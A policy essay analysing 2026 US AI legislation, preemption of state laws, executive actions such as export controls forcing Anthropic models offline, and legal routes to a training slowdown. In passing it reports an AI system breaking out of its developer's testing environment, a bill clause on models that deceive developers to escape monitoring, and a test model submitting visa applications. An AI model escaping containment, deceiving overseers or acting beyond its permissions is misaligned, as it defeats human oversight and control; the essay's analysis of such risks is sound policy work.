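Most of the named critics in 2026 objected to preemption. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, said the June federal draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their objection would not apply to a disclosure law that left state laws in place.

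Some advocates of a halt distrust modest measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He was writing about a pause rather than a transparency law, but anyone who finds a six-month pause inadequate is unlikely to be satisfied with a law that makes developers publish safety plans.

People who want nothing stronger than disclosure can also support a disclosure bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" instead of "micromanaging model development", according to Lori Trahan's office. Bullock and Hammond could both support the same bill in 2026 and later disagree about its successor.

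New York offers the best state-level evidence that transparency laws replace restraint. Its legislature had already passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, but Governor Hochul signed a replacement that closely copied California's transparency law. If California had passed nothing, she might still have demanded a weaker act, but she would have had no ready-made text to ask for.

Transparency laws can both lead to restraint and replace it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious accident gives Congress one chance to pass a compute cap. Without an earlier transparency law, the cap has a 30% chance of passing. If it passes, it has a 40% chance of working, because officials start out knowing little about who is training what. The chance of a working cap is then 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%.

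With a transparency law in place, many members think the problem is being handled, so the chance that a cap passes falls to 20%. But officials now know the industry, so the chance that the cap works if it passes rises to 70%. The overall chance of a working cap is then 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%, a small improvement. If the chance of passage fell below about 17%, the transparency law would have done more harm than good for someone who wants a cap.

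### The June draft

One proposal changed across the federal bills of 2026. Obernolte and Trahan released the first version, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a discussion draft on June 4. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits twice a year. DLA Piper found that these parts "borrow heavily" from the California, New York and Illinois measures, as the first-step view predicts.

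The same draft contained the three-year bar on state laws about model development. The Washington Examiner reported that existing state laws would survive. But Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the bill would have "federalized". The draft did not distinguish federalizing a state law from preempting it.

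The state laws gave Congress a text to copy and a reason to stop states from passing more of them. In exchange for a block on new state laws, developers would have faced federal audits, but the audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

According to DLA Piper, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already started running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

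### The July bill

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Several of the changes brought the federal text closer to the state laws:

- FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, noted that the June draft did not cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The July bill did, in nearly the same words as the states.
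- The June draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The July bill dropped that minimum for basic duties, so a startup with no sales would have had to report incidents, as it must in California.
- The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York.

The power to suspend a model's development for imminent danger was new. No state has such a power, so the drafters can't have copied it from one. Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed to an event "just this week", when an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, according to Jay Obernolte's office. But the section on emergency orders is about 17 pages long, with detailed rules on hearings and appeals. Congressional lawyers are unlikely to have drafted all of that in a few days, so the escape probably did more to win support for the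 power than to inspire it.

An earlier series of events fits the timing better. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had dangerous hacking abilities, which led to a federal process for reviewing new models. In June, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress.

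The July bill would have let the government stop a frontier model through emergency orders. But under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, those orders would have been the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict one because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted a longer or industry-wide halt on those grounds would have needed a new law.

The preemption became narrower, which Trahan's office attributed to feedback on the June draft. It no longer covered every rule on model development, but its clause on outside auditing covered any catastrophic-risk rule requiring developers to obtain "approval as a condition of, or in connection with, the development, training" or release of a model. That wording would probably have blocked a state from requiring a license to train models.

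The July preemption also had no expiry date. The June draft would have let a state try again after three years, but the July bill would have made it wait for Congress to change the law. In that respect, the "narrower" version was a more lasting obstacle. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which broadly supported the bill, asked that state laws at least stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

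### From September to December

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, partly because, he said, the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related shares then fell worldwide on September 14, after the leaders of several large AI companies called for a slower pace. By then, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would have let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions.

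The draft that Stan described would still have overridden state AI laws, so alarm about AI had led senators to consider stronger duties but not yet to give up preemption.

In November, the month Democrats won both chambers, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version keeps stronger state laws in force and provides for corrective orders. Two more proposals followed at the start of December. Schiff's MONITOR Act includes a release license, and the draft SAFE AI Act includes possible limits on the pace of development. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

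The election is a plausible reason for the change. Trahan had needed Republican partners while Republicans ran the House, and she could offer them a single national standard. With a Democratic majority on the way, she had less need to offer it. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan said the two were still talking. The SAFE AI Act does have a Republican sponsor, Rep. Celeste Maloy, so at least one Republican will accept regulation without preemption.

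| Version | Main change | Events shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Disclosure and audits; a three-year ban on state laws about model development | Mythos announcement; Trump's order on voluntary reviews |
| July bill | Emergency orders; narrower preemption with no end date | Seven weeks of feedback; export controls on Anthropic's models; an AI system's escape |
| November revision | Corrective orders; stronger state laws stay in force | September alarm and the midterms |
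| December bills | Release license; possible limits on pace | The same events, and the revised FRONTIER Act |

### How much the state laws explain

The state laws are a good explanation for the wording of the federal bills but a poor one for why the bills grew stronger. No state law required a license for releasing a frontier model or let an official limit how fast capabilities grow. Federal drafters had a closer precedent for licensing in the administration's own reviews, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing those reviews.

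Even the wording comes only partly from transparency laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold. S.B. 1047 used it again in 2024 and also called for annual outside audits. Some of what Congress took from disclosure laws had come from S.B. 1047, a stronger bill that failed.

Timing is also a problem for the first-step view. Its supporters expect incident records and experienced staff to help bring about stricter rules, but only California's frontier law was in force for most of 2026. California's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027, and New York's office starts receiving filings in January. Legislators did not need a state filing to learn of the July escape, which was made public by Hugging Face, the company whose systems the model had reached, and then by the developer, OpenAI.

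The next two years will be a fairer test of whether records and staff matter. The argument that transparency laws are a first step toward restraint will look stronger if sponsors of a cap cite California's incident data, or if New York's regulators ask for power to stop a training run. It will look weaker if companies answer every proposal for a cap by pointing to the reports they already file.

Events in 2026 did not fit well with the view that transparency laws replace restraint, either. By December, states had enacted three transparency laws, and Congress had stronger proposals before it than at any earlier time. If those laws had satisfied the demand for action, we would expect fewer such proposals. But introducing a bill is easy, and the substitution may appear only when leaders choose which bill gets a vote. They might well choose a disclosure bill with many supporters over the SAFE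 AI Act.

### Cigarette warnings

Cigarettes are a long-studied case in which a disclosure rule came before restrictions. The California report also discusses tobacco, mainly as an example of companies hiding what they knew about a danger.

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within months the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, adopted a rule requiring cigarette packs and advertisements to carry a warning that smoking could cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress stepped in before the rule took effect. Its 1965 labeling act required a milder warning on packs, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health".

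The industry accepted a small label, and in return the act barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on the pack. It also stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. In *The Atlantic* in 1965, the journalist Elizabeth Drew called this a victory for the cigarette lobby, and the historian Allan Brandt reached a similar judgment in *The Cigarette Century* (2007).

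Events near the end of the ban on advertising rules support the other view. Early in 1969 federal regulators proposed taking cigarette commercials off radio and television, and the FTC again prepared to require warnings in advertisements. Congress had to act or let the agencies decide. It passed a law that ended the commercials after January 1, 1971, so a binding limit followed the label within six years. But the same law stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no end date.

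Limits on the product itself took far longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 by five votes to four. The majority relied partly on the labeling act and five later tobacco laws. It reasoned that Congress had created its own, milder scheme and so could not have meant to let the FDA ban cigarettes. Congress gave the agency authority to set standards for cigarettes in 2009, 44 years after the first label.

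That ruling shows the risk of passing a weak law that is presented as complete. A court might have read the July FRONTIER Act the same way, as proof that Congress had considered how to stop dangerous AI and chosen temporary orders against individual developers. The comparison has limits because far more congressional districts depended on tobacco companies in 1965 than depend on AI developers now. Smoking also kills over decades, while even a six-year delay would cover many generations of AI models.

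Disclosure rules can be followed by restrictions, as they were for artificial trans fats, once common in margarine and fried food. The FDA required food labels to list them from 2006. New York City voted in December 2006 to restrict them in restaurants, California followed in 2008, and in 2015 the FDA decided to remove their main source from the national food supply. The federal labeling law limited what states could require on a label but let cities and states restrict the ingredient. The December AI bills are closer to that arrangement than the July bill was, because they leave room for stronger state laws.

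## Whether a slowdown needs a legislative vote

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models without a vote in Congress. A government can therefore restrain AI developers to some extent without a legislative vote. It is much less clear that a government can slow training this way, or keep it slow for years.

### Federal review of new models

In a June 2 executive order, President Trump asked companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). This needed no new law, because a president can tell agencies to examine models that companies share voluntarily. The order also said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, as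 quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

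Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and worked with officials on the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). But the administration had also tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release, an official told Axios, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

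On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch around July 8. No known law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused. The Center for American Progress concluded that the review was voluntary "in name only" and that the president now controlled when companies could release their best models.

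Two episodes are weak evidence of a settled licensing system. A real license has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in August but didn't publish it. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the framework was still secret on October 13, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. A threat can still work well without the features of a real license, and the less often a company refuses, the less evidence of coercion there will be.

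Even a strict review of this kind would delay releases more than it would slow development. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 100 days and each one waits 30 days for clearance. The public gets the models on days 130, 230 and 330 instead of 100, 200 and 300. The releases are still 100 days apart, and the company can use each model internally during the wait. Training slows only if the company needs the revenue from one model to fund the next, or holds back a training run because it expects trouble getting the model cleared.

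### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. It asks developers for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
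- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The first layer covers training, which the June review did not. But a company that finds something alarming while monitoring a run has promised only to fix the problem, not to stop the run. Trump, who opposes new regulation, called the accord "morally binding". It specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

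Existing law might provide some enforcement for a voluntary slowdown accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public safety promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. A company that copied the accord into its California safety framework would also risk a fine if it broke those commitments.

The accord says that its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. So within a day of the signing, the two disagreed about whether anything should follow it.

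Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first meeting and did not discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that late reports of incidents "will not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. One vice chair is building a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and similar events.

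In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines for the accord's promises. By December 31, each is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards, and they aim to have held a first meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit has not started.

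| Step | Legal authority | Training or release? | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review order, June 2 | The president's power to direct agencies | Release | No penalty in the order |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 12 | Export-control law, disputed | Access to finished models | Fines, or prison for willful violations |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None; a request | Release | No stated penalty, but the June 12 directive was a recent example |
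| Accord, September 29 | None; a promise | Both, but it restricts neither | No stated consequence |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 15 | A charter; no power over companies is known | Mainly incidents and audits | A warning |

Only the June 12 directive compelled anyone. Its great advantage over legislation was speed, since a government that discovered a dangerous model could hardly wait for Congress to pass a law. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, points out that the directive took effect immediately, without a court case or administrative process first.

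### Pauses by the companies themselves

A company can also stop training whenever it likes, but a promise to do so is least reliable when competition is closest. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it gave up that firm commitment, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees, tries to address this problem. The signers, who include chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, want tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in the words of the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. They are asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate halt. A person could sign it whether they think a pause would be premature or want one as soon as inspectors can verify it.

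If the companies agreed to pause together, they would risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because they would be competitors agreeing to hold back a product, even if their motive was safety. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 may offer a way around this. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defense, and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

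An agreement to suspend training would stretch the act, which is mostly about getting companies to produce more. But an administration could argue that an uncontrolled AI system threatens national defense, and since the companies would have consented, they would be unlikely to sue. This may be the most promising legal route to a training pause without a vote. However, the agreement would fail if one major developer stayed out, and Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, are not among the accord's six signers.

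Research has been paused before without a vote in Congress. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced safety rules the next year. The National Institutes of Health then attached guidelines to its grants. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and the pause lasted three years. But in both cases the government was paying for much of the research, and it doesn't pay for frontier training runs.

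### An agreement with China

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in September 2026. As of early December, the meeting is not known to have produced any limit on training.

A president can reach some understandings with other countries on his own. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and no legislature voted on it. With no treaty requiring it, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961. President Eisenhower could stop American tests because his own government carried them out, but President Trump does not have that kind of control over a training run at a private company such as Google.

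After an international court told the United States to have certain death sentences reviewed, President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this, because neither the treaties involved nor any act of Congress had made the obligation enforceable in American courts. By the same reasoning, a president's promise to Xi would bind the United States internationally but would not by itself make it illegal for a company to train a model.

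A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and a treaty that required inspections and criminal penalties would almost certainly need a further law. Congress could instead approve an agreement as ordinary legislation, by a majority in each chamber, as it did with a 1972 agreement limiting US and Soviet missiles. A 1961 arms control law requires a treaty or legislation before the United States takes on an obligation to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. Whether this law covers a compute cap depends on whether a frontier model counts as an armament. An agreement that exempted military systems might avoid the question, but China would have little reason to trust it.

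Agreements made without Congress are also easy to leave. President Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. China's negotiators will consider that history when they judge whether the United States would keep an agreement.

### Whether export-control law covers a hosted model

The strongest action so far had an uncertain legal basis. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on its rules for "deemed exports", which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it.

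Several arguments favor the government. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department has controlled exports of encryption software and other dual-use programs for decades. The department also writes to individual companies to require licenses for particular products, as it has done with Nvidia. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority "plausible", though he found the facts murky. One theory he raised is that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon.

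An essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that the letter imposed a license requirement on the two models, not on any particular answers, and never specified which controlled items the answers would help someone build. It adds that the department itself has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Tech Policy Press says the situation is new because export rules deal with separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is a service people can call on at any time. When someone abroad uses a model hosted in the United States, the weights stay in the United States.

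Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit on June 23, according to War on the Rocks. Legion argues that no statute could support the directive. It relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. That doctrine had featured prominently in February, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. No ruling on Legion's claims is known as of early December.

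The critics' reading of the text seems better, at least for a model that never leaves American servers. But courts often defer to the government on national security, and the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of agencies. A company that expects to win after a year in court may still give in immediately.

### Existing statutes that might stop training

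A training halt would be harder to base on current law than a limit on access was. The table lists the existing federal statutes most likely to support a halt.

| Statute | How a president might use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Keep foreign staff away from an unreleased model | Americans could continue the run |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Declare an emergency and block foreign money, customers or suppliers | It needs a largely foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction, and it exempts informational materials |
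| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make data centers put government work ahead of training | It exists to secure production, and many of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
| Communications Act (1934), war powers | Close facilities for wire communication | It needs a war or threat of war, and a data center may not count as such a facility |

The June directive covered employees, and many AI researchers are not American citizens. If the Commerce Department applied the same rule to a half-trained model, the developer might lose access to many of the people working on it. That would be a clumsy slowdown, because its size would depend on the staff's citizenship rather than the model's danger.

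None of these laws clearly lets a president forbid an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff and chips. An administration could combine them, or threaten to, and a developer with large government contracts might comply. This pressure works on a few known companies for a short time, but it is poorly suited to a general rule such as a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which a new developer would need to be able to read and obey.

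### What only Congress can provide

Only Congress can create a federal crime. The executive can sometimes extend an existing crime to new conduct. For example, it can write new export rules, and willfully breaking export rules already carries up to 20 years in prison. But no existing law makes it a crime to train too large a model. The cabinet-level agency in Sanders and Casar's bill would also need a statute. A president can set up a task force, as Trump did, but can't give it powers over companies unless a law grants them.

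New funding also requires legislation. Agencies can move some existing funds and staff to model testing, but permanent inspectors at every large data center would need an appropriation. Congress can refuse it, or forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a halt.

The biggest weakness of a halt imposed by executive order is that a later president can revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A halt meant to last 20 years would span five presidential terms. If the chance of it being kept in place were 70% each term, a figure made up for illustration, it would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of lasting the full 20 years. A statute is harder to repeal because that takes another act of Congress.

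People who want restraint have another reason to prefer a statute, which is that a president who can approve models in secret can favor a company he likes. The Center for American Progress imagines one party's national committee getting early access to a new model before an election while the other party's committee gets none. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. But it wants Congress to subject that power to public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional right to overrule the president. Schiff's MONITOR Act would put a release license into law.

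A failed vote could also limit what a president may do alone. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress and uncertain when Congress has been silent. If the House and Senate voted down a training halt, a president who later ordered one in an emergency would be in roughly Truman's position. Without a vote, the president can still argue that Congress left the matter open.
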